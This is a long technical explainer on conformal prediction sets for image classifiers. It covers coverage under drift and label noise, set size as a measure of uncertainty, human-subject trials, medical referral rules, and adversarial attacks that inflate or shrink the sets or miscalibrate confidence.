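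Suppose the images drift so that this distance grows by 0.0001 with each image. With 1,000 equally weighted calibration images, the bound allows a coverage loss of up to 10 percentage points. Using only the latest 200 reduces this to 2 points but makes the threshold less precise. The bound applies whether the change is accidental or deliberate. Because the distances are usually unknown, the bound is more useful for deciding which data to rely on than for calculating the coverage a user actually gets.

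Weights can't help with images whose true class is not among the K labels, since no set can then contain the right answer. The best a method can do is to return an unusually large set, or an empty one, as a warning. Akhavan Attar and colleagues calibrated a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and gave it photographs of places from another collection, Places365. At α = 0.1, the average RAPS set grew only from 3.13 to 3.70 labels, and the average APS set from 3.17 to 6.18. Their energy-based version of APS returned 86.8 of the 100 labels, a much clearer warning, but the version with the RAPS penalty returned only 5.5. (CIFAR-100 has a few classes of its own for scenery, such as forest and sea, so some of the photographs probably did have a suitable label.)

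### Mislabelled calibration images

Calibration labels can also be wrong by accident. The guarantee then applies to the labels annotators would record, whereas users care about the true ones. Coverage of the true labels differs from coverage of the recorded labels by at most the share of images with a wrong label, and whether it is higher or lower depends on the kind of mistake.

Random mistakes in the labels usually make the sets too large. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues studied this case in *Conformal Prediction Is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* (2023). A randomly chosen wrong label tends to get a high score, which pushes the threshold up. Suppose 5% of the labels in a problem with 1,000 classes are random and the sets have about five labels. The sets will almost never contain the random labels, so to reach 90% coverage of the recorded labels they must contain the true label for about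 94.7% of images (0.90/0.95). If the share of random labels exceeds α, the sets become very large. With 12% random labels at α = 0.1, even sets that always contained the true label would cover only 88% of the recorded labels. To reach 90%, they would also have to contain a sixth of the random labels, which requires about 167 labels per set on average.

Mistakes that agree with the classifier have the opposite effect. If annotators and the classifier both mistake malamutes for huskies, the recorded label gets a low score and the threshold is too low. If 5% of labels are wrong in this way, the sets can contain the recorded label for 90% of images but the true label for only 85%. A test set with the same mistakes won't reveal the shortfall, because coverage is also measured against the recorded labels.

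## Set size as a measure of uncertainty, and how people use it

The size of a prediction set indicates the classifier's uncertainty only if the score produces larger sets for images that the classifier is more likely to get wrong. People commonly take a large set as a sign of uncertainty, but the coverage guarantee alone does not justify this, because it limits only how often the sets miss the true label. The guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise, in which case a set's size has nothing to do with the image.

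### Small sets that are wrong

LAC, APS and RAPS all depend on softmax probabilities, so when a classifier gives a wrong label a very high probability, the prediction set tends to be small and contain only wrong labels. In the CIFAR-100 example from Akhavan Attar and colleagues, the wrong top label had a probability of 0.998. The other 99 labels shared the remaining 0.002, so LAC returns only the wrong label unless its threshold is at least 0.998.

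The coverage guarantee only loosely limits how often single-label sets are wrong. If a share s of all images get a single label, at most α/s of those labels are wrong on average, because the sets omit the true label for at most a share α of all images. If α = 0.1 and half the images get one label, up to 20% of those labels could be wrong. In the abdominal CT experiment of Octadion and colleagues, RAPS tuned for small sets returned one label for nearly all of the 17,778 test images, and about 1,200 of these labels were wrong.

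A RAPS penalty strong enough to cap set size also hides differences among hard images, because a fairly hard image and an extremely hard one can get sets of the same size.

Different scores can also give the same image sets of very different sizes. Hirsch and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set*, show one CT image that got six labels with APS, three with randomized RAPS and two with their own method, which uses a second network to predict a separate threshold for each image. On average, APS returned 4.1 labels and randomized RAPS 2.3, both with about 90% coverage. The APS average is hard to explain. Their naive sets, which add labels in the same order until their total probability reaches 0.9, covered 95% with only 2.6 labels, so APS sets with less coverage should have been smaller. The earlier ImageNet results, where APS sets averaged 19.7 labels and LAC sets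 1.65 with the same ResNeXt-101, are better evidence.

Set sizes are comparable between images only if the classifier, score, error rate and calibration set are the same. Under these conditions, size can indicate how difficult an image is for the classifier. For example, APS sets from ResNet-152 were about six times as large when the model ranked the true label fourth to sixth as when it ranked it first.

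### What an empty set means

LAC must return some empty sets when the classifier's accuracy is higher than the coverage. Suppose a classifier is right for 97% of images and LAC's coverage is exactly 90%. Every LAC set that isn't empty contains the top label, so LAC leaves out a correct top label only when the set is empty. This must happen for at least 7% of images, because coverage would otherwise be above 90%. An empty set always misses the true label, so at most 10% of the sets can be empty. The classifier is therefore right for at least 70% of the images that get empty sets.

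The results of Octadion and colleagues fit this pattern. On the CT images, 18.0% of the LAC sets were empty, and their figures imply that the top label was right for about 70% of those images. On a second dataset, of colon tissue, 25.7% were empty and the top label was right for about 73% of those images. But LAC coverage was only 80.5% on the CT images and 73.0% on the colon tissue, much further below the 90% target than chance would normally produce with thousands of validation images. Test images that were harder than the calibration images could have caused this shortfall, but Octadion and colleagues give no explanation.

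With LAC, an empty set means that no label's probability reached the threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, an image with a probability of 0.93 for fox squirrel gets an empty set, even though 0.93 is high. An empty set therefore doesn't prove that none of the K labels applies. A photograph of something outside the label list may also get an empty set, or the classifier may give a wrong label a high probability.

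With unrandomized APS, an empty set has nearly the opposite meaning: it marks an easy image, whose top label alone exceeds the threshold.

One remedy is to always include the top label, which in the example raises coverage to at least 97%. Another is to choose an error rate below the classifier's own, such as 2%. LAC then no longer has to leave out correct top labels, and it gives some of the harder images several labels.

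### Comparison with top probability and entropy

The probability of the top label and the entropy of all the probabilities are simpler measures of uncertainty. Entropy is

H(x) = −Σ_y p(y) · log p(y)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K labels are equally likely. The table compares the measures for four invented images with ten possible labels. The LAC threshold is 0.80, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. APS adds labels until their total probability reaches 0.93.

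| Probabilities | Top probability | Entropy | LAC set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60, then eight labels at 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1 | 8 |
| Ten labels at 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 10 |

The second and third images have the same top probability, but LAC gives the second image the larger set, while APS gives the third image the larger set. As entropy rises, APS sets grow, but LAC sets grow and then shrink until they are empty.

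For a given threshold, and ignoring randomization, these set sizes depend only on the probabilities, so they contain no information about the image that the probabilities lack. They are also coarser than top probability or entropy. In the earlier ImageNet experiment with APS, more than half of the images got at most one label, but top probability or entropy would still rank them. A prediction set adds a list of specific labels and a coverage guarantee that holds even if the probabilities are poor.

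Whether a prediction set is more useful than probabilities depends on how reliable the probabilities are. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that someone who knows the true probability of every label can work out the best action for any costs of error. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. But the amount of data needed to calibrate the probabilities of all K labels together can grow exponentially with K, so in practice users often have to choose between sets and unreliable probabilities.

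### Ambiguous images and ignorant classifiers

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the image, as when a dog is photographed from so far away that it could be a husky or a malamute. More training data cannot reduce it, but a better photograph can. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the classifier's lack of knowledge, for example because its training data contained few malamutes. More training data can reduce this kind, as can a better classifier or a person who knows the breeds.

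Set size based on softmax probabilities can't show whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous image or from something the model hasn't learned. Suppose an ensemble of ten networks classifies two images. For the first, every network assigns a probability of 0.5 to husky and 0.5 to malamute, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. For the second, five networks assign a probability of 1 to husky and the other five assign 1 to malamute, which suggests that they haven't learned the difference. The average probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so LAC, APS and RAPS treat the two images alike when applied to those averages.

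Akhavan Attar and colleagues argue that the free energy in their score measures epistemic uncertainty. But they also describe free energy as high for ambiguous images, so it does not separate the model's lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the image. The resulting set size still combines the two, and a user who wanted to separate them would also need to see the free energy or the ensemble's disagreement.

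Octadion and colleagues claim that their larger sets reflect genuine anatomical ambiguity. They applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction, to 1,000 CT images. The heat maps were slightly more concentrated for images whose prediction sets contained several labels (a spatial entropy of 15.16, against 15.37 for single labels), often around organ boundaries. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and heat maps can't show whether a better network could tell the organs apart. The images were also only 28 by 28 pixels before enlargement, which they acknowledge may have created some of the uncertainty. The confusion between left and right kidney might be unavoidable at that size but disappear at the scanner's full resolution.

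### Fixing the size and estimating the coverage

Ordinary conformal prediction fixes the coverage and lets the set size vary, which is inconvenient for a doctor who has time to consider only three diagnoses. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) reverses the procedure. The user chooses a rule for the maximum set size, and the method estimates the resulting coverage.

It requires positive scores, such as −log p(y), and compares each score with an average instead of using ranks. For a candidate label y of the new image x, the ratio is

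E_y = s(x, y) / [(S₁ + … + Sₙ + s(x, y)) / (n + 1)]

If the data are exchangeable, the ratio E_y for the true label has an expected value of one, because the n + 1 scores' ratios to their common average all have the same expected value and add up to n + 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this ratio reaches 1/α is at most α, so the set of all labels with E_y < 1/α has coverage of at least 1 − α. The method uses α̃, the smallest α for which this set has at most T labels.

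In the toy example with fox squirrel, marmot, beaver and weasel, the scores are 0.44, 1.44, 2.44 and 3.44. If 999 calibration scores add up to 300, the ratios are about 1.5, 4.8, 8.1 and 11.3. A set of two labels must exclude beaver, so 1/α can be at most 8.1, which makes α̃ 0.12. It would be 0.21 for one label and 0.09 for three.

Because α̃ depends on the image, the usual guarantee no longer applies. What Gauthier and colleagues can prove exactly is

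E[P(the set misses the true label | α̃) / α̃] ≤ 1

If α̃ varies little, the inequality implies that coverage is approximately at least 1 − E[α̃]. The approximation can be poor when α̃ varies a lot. For example, if α̃ is 0.01 for half the images and 0.5 for the rest, 1 − E[α̃] is 74.5%, but the inequality would still allow the sets to miss every true label in the second half, for a coverage of 50%. Gauthier and colleagues also derive a related guarantee that avoids the approximation.

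The user doesn't know E[α̃] but can estimate it by treating each calibration image in turn as the new one, computing its α̃ from the others, and averaging the results. If the scores are bounded and the size rule is stable, the error of this estimate shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 91.1% accurate, using 100, 1,000 or 5,000 calibration images and limiting sets to at most one, two or three labels. Across 200 runs per combination, coverage was always above 1 − E[α̃], and the estimates came close to that value.

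If the maximum set size is the same for every image, the paper notes that it is simpler to count how often the true label is among the top T labels for the calibration images. The new method is useful when the size limit depends on the data, as with a rule that allows more diagnoses for unusual patients.

### How people might use a prediction set

A classifier's user usually has to pick one label or one action, and a prediction set doesn't determine which to pick. Hullman and colleagues formalize several strategies for choosing. Suppose α is 0.1 and a set contains husky and malamute. Before seeing the set, the user gave husky a probability of 0.3, malamute 0.1 and all other breeds together 0.6.

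- Someone who uses the set to check their own judgement might assign 90% to its members in the original proportions. Husky then gets 0.675, malamute 0.225 and the rest 0.1.
- Someone who uses the set to narrow the options might ignore all other breeds and give husky and malamute 0.5 each.
- A cautious user might choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. If the set contains a harmless mole and melanoma, this user sends the patient to a specialist, however unlikely melanoma is.

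The first strategy treats 90% as the probability that this particular set contains the correct label, which the guarantee doesn't imply. Hullman and colleagues found the same misreading in applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. An ideal user would know how often each label is correct when this exact set appears, but nobody has enough data to learn this for thousands of possible sets.

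Doctors may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as what a patient says during the examination. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities are then harder to use, because they are calibrated only for the information in the image. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they would use prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. Ruling out a condition this way requires coverage for that specific class, because sets with the promised average coverage could still miss a rare disease most of the time.

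### Trials with human participants

Prediction sets helped people in one large trial and had mixed effects in another. The first trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), had 450 participants and three tasks: recognizing objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels. On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the classifier's top three labels, and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers matched the RAPS error rate to that of the top-three lists, and told participants the coverage but no label probabilities.

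The effect sizes in the table are differences in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants:

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Mean RAPS set size | Effect of RAPS against no help | Effect of RAPS against top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. People with RAPS sets classified names faster than people working alone, but their speed on the other two tasks did not differ significantly.

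RAPS sets were shorter on average than the top-three lists and also varied in size. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the benefit to both differences, so the trial doesn't show that people interpret set size as uncertainty. The benefit was largest for sets with one label, where participants no longer had to choose. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with 50 new participants and sets that averaged 2.77 labels, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Accuracy at each set size was about the same as before, but fewer sets had a single label.

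People helped by a classifier also don't always do better than the classifier alone. People given RAPS sets did better than the classifier at recognizing objects, but not on the other two tasks. For some objects that the classifier recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people given the sets tended to do worse than people without help.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave people a much larger choice, the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. Each of the 600 participants labelled four ordinary images and 12 that were heavily corrupted, for example by blur or snow. One group saw no predictions, another saw the top label with its softmax probability, a third saw the top ten labels with their probabilities, and a fourth saw a RAPS set with 95% target coverage and no probabilities.

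On ordinary images, people shown prediction sets were less accurate than people shown the top-one or top-ten predictions. On corrupted images, the sets improved accuracy, especially when the sets were small. Participants were willing to pay about the same for each kind of display, so if anything they undervalued the sets.

Several differences between the trials could explain the results. Cresswell and colleagues compared RAPS sets of about two labels with lists of three labels without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many images with large sets, so the sets for ordinary images averaged about 20 labels. The alternatives in their trial also came with probabilities that were well calibrated on ordinary images. A short set seems to help people more than a slightly longer fixed list, but a long set can help less than well-calibrated probabilities.

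The advantage on corrupted images partly reflects the choice of images. The top-ten lists contained the true label for 60% of the hard corrupted images with smaller RAPS sets and 20% of those with larger ones. The RAPS sets contained it for 90% of the images in both groups, but they averaged 30 labels in the first group and 91 in the second. Zhang and colleagues note that coverage on corrupted images was about 80% in other selections they tried. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee any level of coverage on these images, because they aren't exchangeable with the calibration images.

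Both trials let participants choose labels outside the set. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez with 16 labels, in which people who had to choose from the set tended to be more accurate than people who could ignore it, provided the classifier was well calibrated. This restriction stops people from choosing outside a set that contains the true label, but it also prevents them from answering correctly when the set doesn't contain it.

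### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

Setting a separate threshold for each group equalizes coverage but can make the benefits of prediction sets less equal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 people on three tasks. In the image task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose among 20 occupations. The researchers grouped the photographs by the person's apparent age.

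A single RAPS threshold gave coverage that differed by up to 11.4 percentage points between age groups, while average set sizes differed by only 0.75 labels. Separate thresholds reduced the coverage gap to 2.6 points but increased the size gap to 3.16 labels, because the harder groups needed larger sets. The table shows odds ratios, the odds of a correct answer with prediction sets divided by the odds without them:

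| Age group in the photographs | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |

The ratio between the largest and smallest benefit rose from 1.26 to 1.51. It also rose in the other two tasks, where the groups were women and men, from 1.12 to 1.33 for classifying biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for recognizing emotions in speech.

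Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead of coverage. The results point in the same direction across three tasks, which supports their explanation that people benefit from small sets, but the evidence for any one group is limited. The apparent harm for older and unknown ages was not statistically significant, and they report the ratios between groups without a significance test. Equalizing set sizes would also make the sets miss the true label more often in the harder groups, which matters most when users rely on the set to rule labels out.

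### Medical images and referral to a person

A referral rule accepts the classifier's answer when the prediction set is small and sends the image to a person when the set is large. The simplest rule accepts the answer only when the set has exactly one label. If reviewers have less time, the rule can refer only images whose sets exceed some larger size and return the other sets as short lists of possible labels.

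Medical imaging is the most obvious use. Gauthier and colleagues cite the work of Olsson and colleagues, published in Nature Communications in 2022, which used conformal prediction to estimate diagnostic uncertainty in AI-assisted pathology. Octadion and colleagues don't test a referral rule, but their results on 17,778 CT images of organs allow one to calculate what two simple rules would have done:

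| Referral rule | Images referred | Accuracy on the other images | Share of classifier errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Several labels, RAPS tuned for even coverage | 7.0% | 95.8% | 43% |
| Empty set, LAC | 18.0% | 98.2% | 78% |

With RAPS tuned for even coverage, 964 sets had two labels, 192 had three and 88 had four or more. Referring only images whose sets had at least three labels would have reduced the reviewers' work to 280 images. With RAPS tuned for small sets, the same rule would have referred only ten images and left nearly all of the classifier's errors uncorrected.

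The LAC rule refers exactly those images whose top probability is below a cutoff, so it doesn't need prediction sets. It finds a larger share of the errors partly because it refers more images. The figures don't show which rule would find more errors if both referred the same number of images, and a fair test of set size as a referral signal would need that comparison.

The coverage guarantee also doesn't directly limit the errors that remain after referral. With α = 0.1 and 93% of the images getting one label, it allows up to 10.8% of those labels to be wrong, compared with 4.2% in this experiment. A hospital that wants at most 1% errors among accepted images should use its own labelled images to choose a cutoff that meets this target. It should also check the referral rate regularly, since new equipment or an attacker could change the set sizes.

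Referral helps only if the reviewers do better than the classifier on the images they receive. In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people working without help were slower and less accurate on items for which the classifier produced larger sets. Set size can direct attention to hard images, but people tend to find those images hard too.

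## Why prediction sets are a target for attacks on uncertainty

An attacker can mislead the user of a conformal classifier without changing the classifier's top prediction. Adding or removing a few labels in the prediction set changes how certain the classifier seems, and therefore which images a person checks. The coverage guarantee offers little protection because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the images or the data, and it doesn't limit the size of the sets.

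### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input in order to alter a model's output, usually one too small for people to notice. If x is the original image and x̃ the altered one, the attacker has to keep the change within a perturbation budget ε:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the L₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores them in steps of 1/255. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, which is common in experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every value by up to eight steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives an L₂ norm of 1.74, whereas changing one value from 0 to 1 gives an L₂ norm of only 1 but far exceeds the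 L∞ budget.

An attacker can find a harmful perturbation by computing the gradient of some quantity, such as the probability of the top label, with respect to the colour values. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in the direction that helps the attacker. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. Both are white-box attacks, in which the attacker needs to know the network's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker must either work from the outputs for submitted images or compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers.

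### What attackers may want and where they can interfere

An attack on prediction sets can have several aims:

- Remove the true label, so that coverage falls.
- Inflate the sets, so that they tell the user less and more images seem to need checking.
- Shrink the sets, so that the classifier seems more certain than it should.
- Make coverage uneven, for example by removing true labels only from photographs taken at night.

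*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) classifies attacks on other uncertainty measures in a similar way. Lowering the reported uncertainty threatens a system's integrity, because users accept answers they should have checked. In one of the paper's examples, police trust a crowd count that is far too low. Raising the uncertainty threatens availability, because users start to disregard the system or have to check everything. In another example, hospital doctors waste time on scans that only seem uncertain.

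Uneven coverage is hard to detect from average coverage. If night-time images make up 5% of the total and their coverage falls from 90% to 50%, overall coverage falls by only 2 percentage points. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) discusses such differences between groups but doesn't describe an attack that exploits them.

An attacker can interfere at three points. Altering a test image changes only that image's scores. Altering the training data, known as poisoning, changes the classifier and potentially its scores for every image. Poisoning the calibration data leaves the classifier unchanged but moves the threshold q̂, which affects every future prediction set. Even accidental labelling mistakes can move the threshold up or down, and an attacker can choose the mistakes that move it furthest.

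### When is a prediction set reliable?

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, define reliability separately for each image. Let C(x) be the set that a method returns with clean data and C̃(x) the set it returns after tampering. For a given limit on the tampering, the set is

- coverage reliable if the attacker can't remove any label, so C(x) ⊆ C̃(x) in every case;
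- size reliable if the attacker can't add any label, so C̃(x) ⊆ C(x) in every case;
- robust if both hold, so that the set stays exactly the same.

Their definitions concern poisoned training and calibration data. They limit how many examples the attacker may insert, delete or relabel. Altering an image by any amount counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The same definitions make sense for an altered test image if the limit is a perturbation budget instead.

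A prediction set is coverage reliable only if an attack cannot remove any label from it, even a wrong one. If an attack reduces the set for a photograph of a dog from {cat, dog, fox} to {dog}, the set is not coverage reliable, even though it still contains the true label. A set that missed the true label before the attack can still be reliable. A method that always returns all K labels is also reliable, so Scholten and Günnemann also require the usual coverage on clean data and reasonably small sets.

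*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines coverage under attack as P(Y ∈ C(h(X, ε))), where h is any procedure that alters an image within the budget ε, and C is the ordinary conformal set. This probability measures how often, on average over images, the sets still contain the true label, whereas the reliability definitions concern whether anything in a particular set can change.

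### Two attacks that keep the same top label

In the earlier example, a classifier gave cat a probability of 0.55 and dog 0.25. With LAC and a threshold of q̂ = 0.80, a label needs a probability of at least 0.20, so the set was {cat, dog}. Suppose an attacker can produce either of the following outputs with a small perturbation:

| Label | Original image | After inflation | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
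| Cat | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Fox | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Wolf | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.01 |
| Lynx | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Prediction set | Cat, dog | Cat, dog, fox, wolf | Cat |

The top label is cat in all three cases, so accuracy doesn't change. The inflated set has twice as many labels as the original. The smaller set looks like a confident prediction, but if the animal is a dog, the true label is now missing.

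Changing the prediction set can take a smaller shift in the logits than changing the top label. If the other logits stay fixed, an attacker can remove dog from the set by lowering its logit by 0.29, but would have to raise that logit by 0.79 to make dog the top label.

If an attack leaves the top label unchanged and every prediction set includes that label, coverage can't fall below the classifier's accuracy, because the sets still contain the true label for every image the classifier gets right. ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 78.3% on ImageNet, so such an attack could reduce its coverage from 90% to 78.3% at worst. Coverage can fall further if the attacker also changes top labels or if some sets become empty.

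The score determines how far an attacker can inflate the sets. With a minimum probability of 0.20, LAC can return at most five labels, whereas an APS set with a threshold of 0.93 would contain 930 of 1,000 labels if all were equally likely. A heavy RAPS penalty also limits inflation by capping the set size.

### Attacks on confidence, ensembles and dropout

Researchers first considered uncertainty as a defence. A classifier's output is often uncertain for an image that an attacker has pushed just across the boundary between two labels, so a system could reject such images. Ledda and colleagues recount a defence that ran a network many times with randomly chosen units switched off (dropout) and measured how much its outputs varied. It caught 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, with 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also reduced this variation. It got past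 the defence 98% of the time, although it needed notably large perturbations.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced ACE, an attack that changes a classifier's confidence but not its predicted label. ACE takes one gradient step that lowers the confidence if the predicted label is right and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the label, ACE halves the step and tries again, and it leaves the image unaltered if 15 attempts fail.

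They measured the damage for a user who accepts only the most confident predictions. The error rate among these depends on the share of images the user accepts, and the table gives its average over all possible shares. (They call this average the area under the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of images accepted.) These are white-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers:

| Classifier and confidence measure | Accuracy | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
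|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, top probability | 76.0% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet-50s | 77.6% | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet-50s | 77.8% | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
| MobileNetV2, top probability | 71.9% | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| MobileNetV2, 30 dropout runs | 71.8% | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Ensembles helped against the smaller perturbation but hardly at all against the larger one. Another network, EfficientNet-B0, reached an average of 55.3% at ε = 0.005. At its accuracy of 77.7%, the average would be 55.8% if every wrong prediction had higher confidence than every right one. The attack had therefore almost completely reversed the confidence ranking, and nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

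The budgets are so small that the results partly depend on how the attacker delivers the image. A change of 0.005 is 1.3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.0005 is 0.13 steps. If the attacker has to submit such a file, rounding would erase the smaller change, though the larger one might partly survive.

The black-box version of ACE was weaker but still effective. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the perturbations on ten ResNet-50s and applied them to EfficientNet-B0, which raised the average error rate from 6.9% to 18.5% at ε = 0.005. They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network trained to reject images it is likely to misclassify. The error rate among accepted images rose from 0.7% to 8.3% with a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10.

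ACE works only if the attacker knows whether each prediction is right, which they may not. Ledda and colleagues removed this requirement by lowering the uncertainty for every image. Their simplest attack uses PGD to push the average prediction further towards the label that already ranks highest. On CIFAR-10, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, it reduced uncertainty without lowering accuracy, and did so more effectively than attacks designed to change the label as well.

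Another experiment used a mix of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not been trained to classify. Without an attack, the networks were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images. Larger perturbations of those images made the networks less uncertain about them than about the familiar ones, so a user who rejected the most uncertain images would have discarded familiar ones first.

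Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than single networks. Ledda and colleagues measured the disagreement within an ensemble, which fell to about 10⁻⁶ at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv used much smaller perturbations and measured whether right predictions still ranked above wrong ones. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because an ensemble can lose most of its disagreement and still keep some of that ranking.

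Researchers also disagree about adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain from it in one EfficientNet, although by their own figures it cut the average error rate from 29.2% to 14.5% at ε = 0.0005. At ε = 0.005 it made no useful difference. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 adversarially trained networks and reached a more favourable conclusion in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*.

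For each image, the researchers computed the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker could produce. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across the networks, excluding one whose result the researchers consider unreliable. The maximum possible entropy for ten labels is 2.30. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the average difference ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, and the maximum possible entropy is 6.91. These networks therefore limit the manipulation but don't prevent it. All 23 networks were adversarially trained, so the claim that they do better than ordinary networks rests mainly on a theoretical argument for two labels and on the researchers' earlier experiments.

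### Attacks on probability calibration

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tried to make the top probability differ from the accuracy as much as possible without changing any predicted label. They tested four versions. An underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the two highest probabilities, and an overconfidence attack raises the top probability. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does. A random attack gives each image an arbitrary target confidence, which makes the results look less extreme.

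Their main attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It repeatedly tries a change to the image and keeps it if the confidence moves in the desired direction and the label stays the same. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 88.1% and the Vision Transformer 93.5%:

| Attack | ResNet-50: average confidence | ResNet-50: ECE | Vision Transformer: average confidence | Vision Transformer: ECE |
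|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% | 88.2% | 6.4% |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 57.2% |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 12.4% | 97.4% | 4.3% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 60.6% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Random | 51.4% | 55.8% | 47.1% | 54.9% |

The underconfidence attack took an average of 74 queries per image on the ResNet and 119 on the transformer. The overconfidence attack did little harm as measured by ECE, because a network that is right 90% of the time has little room to be overconfident. It improved the calibration of the transformer, which was underconfident before the attack. But ECE is an average, and the few wrong predictions that now have close to 100% confidence can still harm a user.

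These attacks can also be harder to detect than ordinary ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors and scored them by AUC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored between 90% and 100% against the ordinary black-box attack, but 54%, 71% and 90% against the underconfidence version. With white-box attacks on traffic signs, they still scored between 87% and 99%.

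### Why attacking confidence is not enough to change a set

An attack on confidence can leave the prediction set unchanged. In the cat and dog example, suppose an underconfidence attack changes the probabilities to 0.41, 0.40, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.03, making the top two nearly equal. Confidence in cat falls from 0.55 to 0.41, but LAC still returns cat and dog, and APS with a threshold of 0.93 still returns cat, dog and fox.

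An attacker who wants to inflate the set has to bring as many labels as possible within the threshold. This needs a different objective, such as the soft set size from conformal training, which *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses to attack the test image. The attacker can also target a particular label. If a doctor uses the set to rule out melanoma, removing the melanoma label may do more harm than a large change in average set size.

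The calibration set is another difference. A single network's unadjusted softmax probabilities don't depend on held-out images, but a conformal threshold does. (So does the temperature in temperature scaling, so this weakness isn't entirely unique to prediction sets.)

### The case for attacking sets, and the objections to it

The argument that prediction sets are an attractive target has five parts:

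1. The coverage guarantee assumes exchangeability, which an attacker can break.
2. A tiny change in a score can add or remove a whole label.
3. The guarantee doesn't cover set size, so inflating the sets breaks no promise.
4. Checks on accuracy or coverage can miss the attack.
5. People and referral rules act on set size.

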